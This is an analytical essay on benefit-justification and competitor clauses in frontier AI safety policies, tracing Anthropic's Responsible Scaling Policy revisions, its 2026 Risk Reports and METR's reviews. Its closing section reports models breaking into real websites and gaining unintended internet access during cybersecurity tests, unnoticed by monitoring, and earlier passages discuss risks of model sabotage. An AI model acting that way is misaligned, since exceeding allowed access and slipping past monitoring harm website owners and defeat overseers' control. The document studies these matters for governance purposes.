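# Benefit-justification clauses in frontier safety policies and how they get exploited

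## What a benefit clause does in a frontier safety policy

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer publishes its rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Most policies cover the same few dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour by the model. The details differ considerably. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers'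 commitments extend to deleting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), while others stop at pausing development.

Some policies also contain a benefit clause, which lets a developer build or release a model despite a recognised risk if someone, usually the developer, judges that the benefits justify it. The clause's effect depends on where it applies in the process leading to release.

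### From capability threshold to release decision

A frontier safety policy is a series of if-then rules. The developer picks a danger, such as a biological attack, and works out how a model could contribute to it. The developer uses this to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use biological weapons. The developer then tests its models against the threshold, typically during training, before release and after release.

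A model that reaches the threshold needs both security measures and deployment safeguards. Security measures keep thieves from copying the weights. Deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use it, limit what users can get from it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in 2025 how developers then decide whether the model is acceptable with the safeguards in place. The remaining danger is called the residual risk. If it is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or stops. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

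Developers mostly describe this last line in words, saying that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" or "appropriately mitigate" the risk. Older industries tend to use numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Safety engineers commonly hold that an operator whose risk falls between two such lines must keep reducing it for as long as that is reasonably practicable.

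A benefit clause usually affects this last decision. It gives the developer another reason to call the result good enough, without changing the threshold or the tests.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The common starting point for these policies is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to the text in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company committed to publish thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under paragraph IV, signatories develop or deploy a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguard can keep the risks that low, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at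 all".

That rule does not take benefits into account. The word "benefit" appears only once in the text, in a paragraph on transparency. That paragraph lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to "the societal benefit". The signatories also promise to build models that help with "the world's greatest challenges", but they set no release rule based on this aim.

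Each company still sets its own thresholds, and nothing stops it from considering what its models are good for when it decides which risks are intolerable. But defining a risk as intolerable only when benefits fail to justify it would be hard to reconcile with the text of the commitments. Thresholds may rest on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment contexts and "other relevant risk factors", and a benefit is not naturally any of these. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is difficult if the threshold changes with each new estimate of the good a model might do. The natural reading is that benefits may influence where a company sets a threshold but do not excuse crossing it. However, the commitments are voluntary, and the companies kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons.

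### Four kinds of provision

A developer or a legislator who wants to let some risky models through has four main ways of writing that down.

Open weighing is the most general kind of benefit clause. The developer compares a model's expected benefits to people with the harm it might cause, and goes ahead if the benefits outweigh the harm. Ziosi and colleagues found limited references to such weighing in Meta's and Anthropic's 2025 policies.

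An emergency or necessity exception keeps the ordinary rule but suspends it when following it would be dangerous. Anthropic's first policy had such an exception for when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Using the exception required consulting governments.

A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards because another developer has released a comparable model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen policies published by October 2025 refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

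With a waiver, a public authority decides instead of the company. If an applicant makes its case, the authority lifts the rule, usually for a stated use and a limited time. Environmental and chemical regulators have long granted waivers.

A competitor clause rests on small added harm, though it is often discussed as a benefit clause. A developer that invokes it must show only that the danger is already present and that its own model hardly adds to it, and need not show that the model does anyone any good. The clause relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose, rather than absolute risk, the whole risk it poses whatever other models exist. The reasoning is sensible, since strict safeguards may burden a developer heavily and protect nobody if a determined attacker can simply switch to a rival's unprotected model. Yet the baseline is odd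 by the standards of other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Benefit clauses and competitor clauses tend to appear together, partly because both respond to the complaint that a fixed limit disadvantages the developer who respects it and may add little safety. Both also rely on comparing a world with the model to a world without it, where rivals' models still exist. One company's benefit clause can also trigger another's competitor clause. Meta considers benefits when it decides how to release models below its highest risk level, and Williams and colleagues point out that this may incline it towards weaker safeguards, which other companies could then cite as grounds for lowering theirs.

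A developer that counts only the risk a release adds beyond rivals' models should also count only the benefit it adds. If rivals' models already supply most of the danger, they probably supply much of the benefit too, so comparing added risk with total benefit would bias the comparison toward release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) correctly compares added risk with added benefit.

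### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer estimates that a new model has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developer's policy allows at most 0.1%. Rivals already offer similar models, so most of the misuse this one would enable could happen anyway, and the developer estimates that release would add only 0.02 percentage points to the existing risk. These figures are invented, and no developer can yet estimate risk this precisely.

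| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.3% against a limit of 0.1% | Release stops until safeguards remove two-thirds of the risk |
| Weighing of benefits | Expected harm against expected good | Release may go ahead, depending on the estimates |
| Marginal test | 0.02 points against what counts as a meaningful increase | Release goes ahead if the allowed increase is larger than 0.02 points |

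Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people. A 0.3% chance of it amounts to 3,000 expected deaths, so the model would have to save more than 3,000 lives for its benefits to outweigh the risk. If the developer counts only the added 0.02 percentage points, the expected toll falls to 200, and the same model has to save only one-fifteenth as many lives. The choice of baseline can therefore matter more than any estimate of benefits. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed the published policies and found that developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

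The figure of 0.02 is also the least reliable of the three. It assumes that people who would do harm with this model would otherwise do it with another. That may be roughly right for a skilled attacker who can choose among models. It is wrong for accidents such as bad medical advice, which increase with the number of people using an unsafe model, and it can fail when attackers combine two models with different strengths. In those cases the true addition is closer to 0.3. To justify a small number, the developer also has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and rivals do not publish all of that.

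Even a correct marginal test can let risk build up over time. Five releases that each add 0.02 points would all pass, but together they add 0.1, the most the cap allows in total. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also sees a problem with fixed historical baselines, which could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others go ahead, and it considers the choice between the two approaches unresolved.

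A policy can combine the three rules, but the order in which it applies them matters. The Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote a framework for models whose weights anyone can download (Tse et al.). It has a red zone, in which the developer suspends or postpones release, and a lower yellow zone, in which the developer restricts or stages it. Developers are also meant to weigh added risk against added benefit, and to compare a new model with existing ones to decide how intensively to evaluate it. If the 0.1% cap marked the edge of a red zone, the developer would withhold the example model and would weigh risk against benefit only for models below the cap.

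### The case for counting benefits, and the worry about who counts

A cap takes no account of lives saved or harms prevented. In the example, a model with a 0.09% chance of catastrophe and no use beyond writing advertisements would pass the cap, while one with a 0.11% chance that sped up the search for vaccines would not. This problem is worse in AI than in many fields because the useful ability and the dangerous one are often nearly the same. Skill in biology that helps to discover drugs, for example, can also make it easier to build a weapon. Holding a model back also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting where experts from government, industry, academia and civil society discussed the harm of failing to deploy a safe system. The paper concludes that benefits may in some cases outweigh certain increases in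 risk.

Every risk cap above zero includes a judgement about benefits, because if benefits counted for nothing, the right cap would be zero. American aviation rules tolerate a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing, and they tolerate any chance at all because people want to fly. The disagreement is then mostly about when to count benefits and who decides. Benefits can count once, in advance, when somebody sets the limit for all models, or they can count again for each model after the developer has paid to build it.

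Problems start with case-by-case weighing, partly because the measurements are poor. Caputo and colleagues want more work on estimating benefits before anyone compares them with risks. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. When honest estimates of a benefit differ by a factor of ten, whoever chooses among them has a lot of freedom.

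The person who decides whether a benefit clause applies usually works for the developer. The company collects the revenue from a release but bears only part of the loss if it goes badly, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no say. This is the basic worry about benefit clauses, and it arises even when everyone acts in good faith. A benefit clause is often self-judging, meaning that the party that wants to use it also decides whether its conditions are met. A drafter can counter this by assigning the burden of proof (the duty to show that a condition is met, and to lose if it is not shown) and setting a standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be). Even the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, writes that settling acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires "inclusive public discourse" and suitable governance structures.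 For now, as Caputo and colleagues observe, companies set the acceptable levels themselves wherever regulators have not stepped in.

### What "exploited" can mean

People who complain that a company has exploited a clause may have quite different conduct in mind, and each kind calls for different evidence.

If the policy in the example allowed release whenever benefits exceed risks, and the developer published a sincere calculation that they did and released the 0.3% model, then it followed its policy. A critic who calls the clause too generous is objecting to how it was drafted.

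A developer would be stretching the terms of a benefit clause if it counted its own revenue as a benefit to society, cited a rival's much weaker model as "comparable", or called an ordinary commercial race an emergency. To show this, a critic has to compare the clause's wording with the facts the company had when it relied on the clause. Vague wording makes the charge equally hard to prove or refute.

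A company can also rewrite its policy when the policy constrains it. Revision is legitimate in itself, because the Seoul commitments allow for it and a policy written in 2023 was bound to contain mistakes. But suppose the developer raises its cap from 0.1% to 0.5% a month before it releases the 0.3% model. The release then complies with the policy. Whether the developer corrected an error or avoided a commitment depends on when it made the change, what reasons it published, and whether it already knew that the old limit would have stopped the model.

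## Anthropic's policy: from an emergency exception to a general weighing of benefits

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The grounds on which it may go ahead with a dangerous model changed twice, becoming broader both times.

| Versions | Ground for going ahead despite the risk | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible |
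| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | A rival reaches a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Anthropic believes that the benefits justify the risks | Explain its reasoning in a Risk Report |

### The emergency exception

Anthropic (2023) built its first policy on "AI Safety Levels", which it modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. If its models became too capable for the safeguards in place, Anthropic would pause training or delay release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

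Benefits played a small part. Anthropic was willing to consider, for example, giving vetted cancer researchers access to biology capabilities too dangerous for general release, but only if it could do so safely. Benefits gave Anthropic a reason to look for a safe way to release a capability, but did not justify accepting more risk.

The exception appeared in the paragraph on updating the policy. Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless it was stopped. AI also had to be useful for stopping it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governmental authorities and would present its case publicly "to the extent possible".

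An ordinary commercial rival hardly fits that description, and neither does a model that would do a great deal of good. But the rogue state is only an example, so other emergencies could qualify. Consulting a government also doesn't require obtaining its consent, and Anthropic did not specify which governments it would consult. Since the exception was part of the update process, the board would presumably have had to approve its use after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on changes to the policy.

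In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out the reasoning behind competitor clauses. It measured a model's risk against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

### A footnote about rivals

Thirteen months later, Anthropic reversed that position in the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A footnote to the paragraph on policy changes contains a competitor clause, which applies if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

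The footnote attaches two conditions. Anthropic must acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to reduce that risk through regulation.

This test is much easier to meet than the one it replaced. A careless competitor is enough, even if nobody expects an imminent catastrophe and AI would not help prevent one. Anthropic has to lobby a government but no longer has to consult one about loosening its rules. It also does not have to demonstrate that its own contribution to the risk is small, because it assumes this follows from the rival's behaviour, an assumption that is weakest for accidents.

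Version 2.0 came with a list of eleven "most notable changes." The list mentions neither the new clause nor the loss of the emergency exception, so someone who relied on it would not have learned that Anthropic had changed its position on rivals.

Two smaller updates followed in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the footnote and explained that the company had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" when it set the required safeguards. After that, benefits had no role in decisions about a particular model. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If it then could not supply the safeguards or an adequate substitute, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause the training of comparable models until its security was good enough.

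Version 2.2 narrowed one of those safeguards in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first put the security standard into force. Anthropic's security no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main dangers did not depend on stolen weights.

### Version 3.0: benefits that exceed costs

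The February 2026 rewrite changed the policy's aim. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to describe how it will try to "make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs" from the perspective of the world at large. It acknowledges that the earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It no longer makes that commitment.

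Anthropic instead sets out two lists of safeguards, those it plans to adopt regardless of its rivals and those the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for the most capable models. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that not even a state-backed team would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Version 2.2 had required models at a similar threshold to be protected against theft by states. Anthropic's own plan now consists of ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports.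 Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, so under the policy a large benefit would not justify weakening them.

The benefit clause is one of the requirements for the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, then explain whether, and if so why, Anthropic believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits".

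Read strictly, this only requires Anthropic to explain. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop if the answer is no, although a company that published such an answer would find it hard to continue. Anthropic gives no method for estimating benefits and no ceiling above which they stop mattering. It also sets no standard of proof, although it asks for "a strong argument" when recommending how developers should show that their models are safe.

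The policy is also unclear about what counts as a benefit. The introduction refers to benefits "to the world", which should exclude Anthropic's revenue. But when Anthropic relies on a comparison with rivals, the benefits it discusses may include "considerations related to our mission" and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. If the world is better off with a careful company at the frontier, nearly anything that keeps Anthropic there counts as a benefit. That premise may be true, but Anthropic is badly placed to judge it.

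Version 2.2 listed the Seoul commitments among the promises it helped to satisfy, but version 3.0 does not mention them. Accepting whatever risk the benefits justify is hard to reconcile with the Seoul rule on residual risk. Anthropic did, however, publish its reasons for the change, as the commitments require.

### Who decides

Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide what to train and release. They share their decision with the board and the Trust afterwards, whereas version 2.2 required them to share it before going ahead.

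The procedure changes when Anthropic argues from marginal risk. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on the dangers that rivals already pose, it must add four things to the report:

- what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards
- how far that comparison affected its conclusion
- the benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

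If the marginal argument "plays a major role" in the decision, the policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, overstates this requirement by describing approval as necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk.

Anthropic does not need approval from the board and the Trust if it justifies a release by its benefits alone. Take the invented model from the previous section, with its 0.3% chance of killing a million people. If Anthropic released it on the grounds that rivals' models left only 0.02 percentage points of added risk, the board and the Trust would have to agree. If Anthropic counted the full 0.3% and argued that the model would save more than 3,000 lives, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the release themselves,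 although they would be accepting fifteen times as much risk.

This rule has some logic, because arguments about rivals are the most likely to start a race. But a large claimed benefit is at least as hard to check as a small marginal risk, and the rule gives executives who want a quick decision a reason to emphasise benefits. Anthropic does not say who decides whether a marginal argument played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy.

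The explanation may also come only after the model is released. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not expressly require it to discuss the benefits until the next full report.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic dropped its 2024 competitor clause in version 3.0 and replaced it with three commitments to be more careful, depending on what its competitors do.

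If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can contain the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it does. At any level of capability, if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

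Williams and Freund observe that under the old footnote, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. The change matters because companies know little about one another's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Under version 2.2, the stricter rule stayed in place when Anthropic was uncertain, but now Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. The second commitment is especially fragile because a single careless competitor is enough to cancel it.

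### Revisions up to July 2026

The term "highly capable" determines when the first two competitor commitments in the new policy apply. It also affects outside review. Anthropic must submit a Risk Report to outside reviewers only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. In version 3.0, a model qualified as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

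Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold is reached if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress, plausibly because of automation, has reached double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. On its updates page, Anthropic (2026) described the new wording as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in its changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". The staff-replacement test did add a new way to reach the threshold.

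Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the second route harder. Progress must now be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 10 units a year to 5, and AI tools bring it back to 10. That counts as a doubling under version 3.1, but under version 3.4 progress would have to reach 20.

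Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not AI that merely offsets a slowdown. This distinction is coherent as a definition but less convincing as a rule for when outsiders must check the company's work, because a developer that gets half its progress from AI already depends heavily on systems it may not fully understand. The changelog attributes the revision to issues that came up in discussion and does not indicate that Anthropic had a particular model in mind.

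Other revisions strengthened oversight. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of any Risk Report, including one that justifies a decision by benefits alone, and must approve the choice of reviewers. But the Trust cannot veto the decision, the review may be private, and Anthropic does not have to hold back a model while the reviewers work.

Internal checks became somewhat weaker. Version 3.0 required comments from "separate internal reviewers", while version 3.1 asks only for comprehensive internal feedback. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted report. Since then, Anthropic has had to show it to at least 200 employees, a change the company attributed to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. It now also has to disclose each redaction in the public version.

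Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model used to reach it by significantly helping a capable team, but now it must be able to replace the scarce experts the team would otherwise have to recruit. However, the threshold now covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, whereas it used to cover only far more damaging ones.

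### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic's central argument is that the world may end up less safe if one careful developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

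In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited practical difficulties. Capability tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but further evidence, including a long laboratory trial, had not established that the risk was high. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company could not meet the strictest requirements, since RAND considers the highest of its security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

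The collective-action argument works well against an unconditional pause, but Anthropic's policy was already conditional, because the footnote allowed lower safeguards when a rival went ahead without them. The argument also supports an exception only when rivals are careless, so it does not explain why benefits should justify a serious risk when rivals are careful.

Williams and Freund reply that to use the footnote, Anthropic would have had to argue that it added little risk, which would have tempted it to say so even when it was untrue. Pausing as promised would have meant falling behind. They therefore prefer a company that drops the promise and openly explains why. However, version 3.0 creates a similar temptation to find large benefits. Williams and Freund also do not consider keeping the exception and letting somebody outside the company decide when it applies.

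Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also helped METR develop the idea of these policies. He defends version 3.0 partly by pointing out that "escape clauses" were in the proposal from the beginning. METR suggested that a developer could exceed its own limits if rivals were rushing ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky says a long voluntary pause was never a main goal. He mainly wanted to give companies a strong reason to build safeguards and to give regulators tested practices to draw on.

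This history shows that some of the people behind these policies never expected a company to stop alone. But METR's escape clause had a specific trigger and required an open admission of danger, while the benefit clause has no trigger. Karnofsky now thinks METR's wording was too strong, because there is no single moment when a model clearly becomes dangerous. That fairly describes the evidence on biology. But when nobody can tell whether a risk is high, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Version 2.2 placed that burden on Anthropic, and version 3.0 does not assign it for the weighing of risks and benefits.

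Karnofsky's stronger argument is that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the matching requirements in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same. Staff assessing risk under such a rule know that an honest finding of danger could halt the company. Williams and Freund likewise note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

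This also means that Anthropic rewrote the policy because it expected the old one to constrain it. It did so openly and before any model had reached the limit, so it would be wrong to accuse the company of hiding an evasion. The complaint that it broke a promise is stronger. Version 2.2 began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to be binding, and as Williams and Freund write, Anthropic failed to correct them. The footnote is only a partial defence, since it covered careless rivals and not requirements that had proved too expensive. Karnofsky himself wishes the original policy had sounded less like a unilateral commitment.

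Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic gave up a valuable signal, because a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky instead expects that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a sound commitment.

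Other developers may copy the looser commitments without the Risk Reports that accompany them. Karnofsky hopes they will adopt both, and he accepts that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report. Williams and Freund came to like the new version more as they studied it, largely because of the reports, but they would have liked firmer commitments. They suggest, among other things, requiring board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level. This would place little burden on the company, and it would cover releases that Anthropic justifies by their benefits alone.

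## How Anthropic has weighed risks and benefits in its Risk Reports

Anthropic published two Risk Reports in the first six months after it adopted the benefit clause, one in February 2026 and one in August. In both, it concluded that the benefits of its work justify the risks, although it rated some of the risks higher in August.

### The February report

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* assesses the company's activities as a whole, although most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic rated three risks "very low": that its models would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, that they would sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and that they would automate research fast enough to destabilise the world. It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

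Anthropic then considered the good it can do by remaining one of the world's leading AI developers, rather than the benefits of Opus 4.6 in particular. It focused on what it adds beyond the rest of the industry.

Some of these benefits come from Anthropic's products, and the company puts extra effort into uses such as life sciences, education and healthcare. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70 to 75%, and it reported that in the previous 28 days more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching scientific literature.

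Anthropic also hopes to make safety practices cheap enough for other companies to copy. Its examples include published methods for training models to behave well, an open-source auditing tool called Petri, and filters that block dangerous requests. It argues that only a company competing at the frontier can find out what such practices cost and how to make them cheaper, and that anyone else "would be theorizing".

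Anthropic informs the public and governments about AI. It publishes tests of its models' dangerous abilities, advises policymakers on export controls, and supported California's Senate Bill 53. It believes people take it more seriously because it builds some of the most capable models.

Anthropic is right to count only the benefits it adds. This is a fairly strict standard, because it excludes most of Claude's ordinary usefulness, which rivals' models could largely replace. But the report doesn't estimate how large the remaining benefits are. The number of scientists using a tool measures activity rather than benefit, and a company can offer charities a discount without having one of the world's best models. The argument about safety practices is stronger, but it depends on how many companies adopt them and how much safer those companies become as a result, and Anthropic estimates neither.

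The report also covers a harm that is just as hard to measure. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help other developers build them sooner. Rivals can train their own systems on Claude's answers, infer research ideas from its models, and raise more money because Anthropic has shown that the business works. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation. But Anthropic also thinks acceleration could reduce risk in some ways, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The company wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster progress is good or bad overall.

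The final determination is one short paragraph. Anthropic believes the risks are low, calls acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat", and concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do good. In the executive summary, Anthropic repeats this conclusion without the caveat.

Such a brief treatment of benefits can reasonably be defended, because if a risk is close to zero, even a modest benefit outweighs it and nobody needs to measure the benefit precisely. Anthropic wrote that the benefits section may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. In February, the argument therefore depended almost entirely on whether the risks were in fact low.

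### METR's review of the rating for automated research

METR checked one of those ratings in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which deals with the danger that AI takes over scientific work and speeds it up dramatically. Besides public material and its own tests of Claude models, METR had access to an unpublished supplement from Anthropic with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of AI progress, and the questions from a staff survey.

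Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so could not automate research more generally. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so this claim rested mainly on the survey, which 16 employees answered. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

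Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey. The table containing the key question also referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have influenced the employees.

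METR's other main objection was that AI could be dangerous without replacing every researcher. If it ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate enormously.

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the "very low" rating. It agreed with the rating anyway, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. In its review of a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

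That is a sensible way to judge a model after its release, but Anthropic could not have used such evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6. A company needs an argument for release that doesn't depend on evidence from afterward. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the rating for automated research if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report.

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review in April 2026. In the original version, which assessed the Risk Report as it stood, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, because one of the five employees Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. METR also objected that Anthropic had slightly overstated the software improvements by leaving out the word "modest". METR removed both objections from the updated version because it expected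 Anthropic to correct the text, but its main finding did not change.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it allowed METR to publish and made no redactions. METR hopes that in future such rights will cover only redactions.

### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. An article on the investment platform Webull quotes Anthropic as again saying its models pass a "societal cost-benefit test". *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed blog review of the 186-page document, describes benefits that again belong mostly to the company. They include its safeguards, its support for safety legislation, its refusal to let customers use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, its research on the character and welfare of its models, and its openness about its own failures. Anthropic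 also counted as a benefit its decision to delay the general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

Several of these are ways of limiting harm from Anthropic's own models. Counting them as benefits could count them twice, because the risk ratings already describe residual risk. A filter that blocks questions about weapons lowers the risk rating, so it should count as a benefit only to the extent that other companies copy it or learn from it.

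| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and other misaligned behaviour | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known kinds, low for new ones | Low but not negligible |
| Cost-benefit test | Passed | Passed |

Anthropic raised the rating for misaligned behaviour after its models broke into real websites during cybersecurity tests. According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions, and Anthropic noticed only when similar events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This weakens one of its main arguments for low risk, that its monitoring would catch a model that behaved badly.

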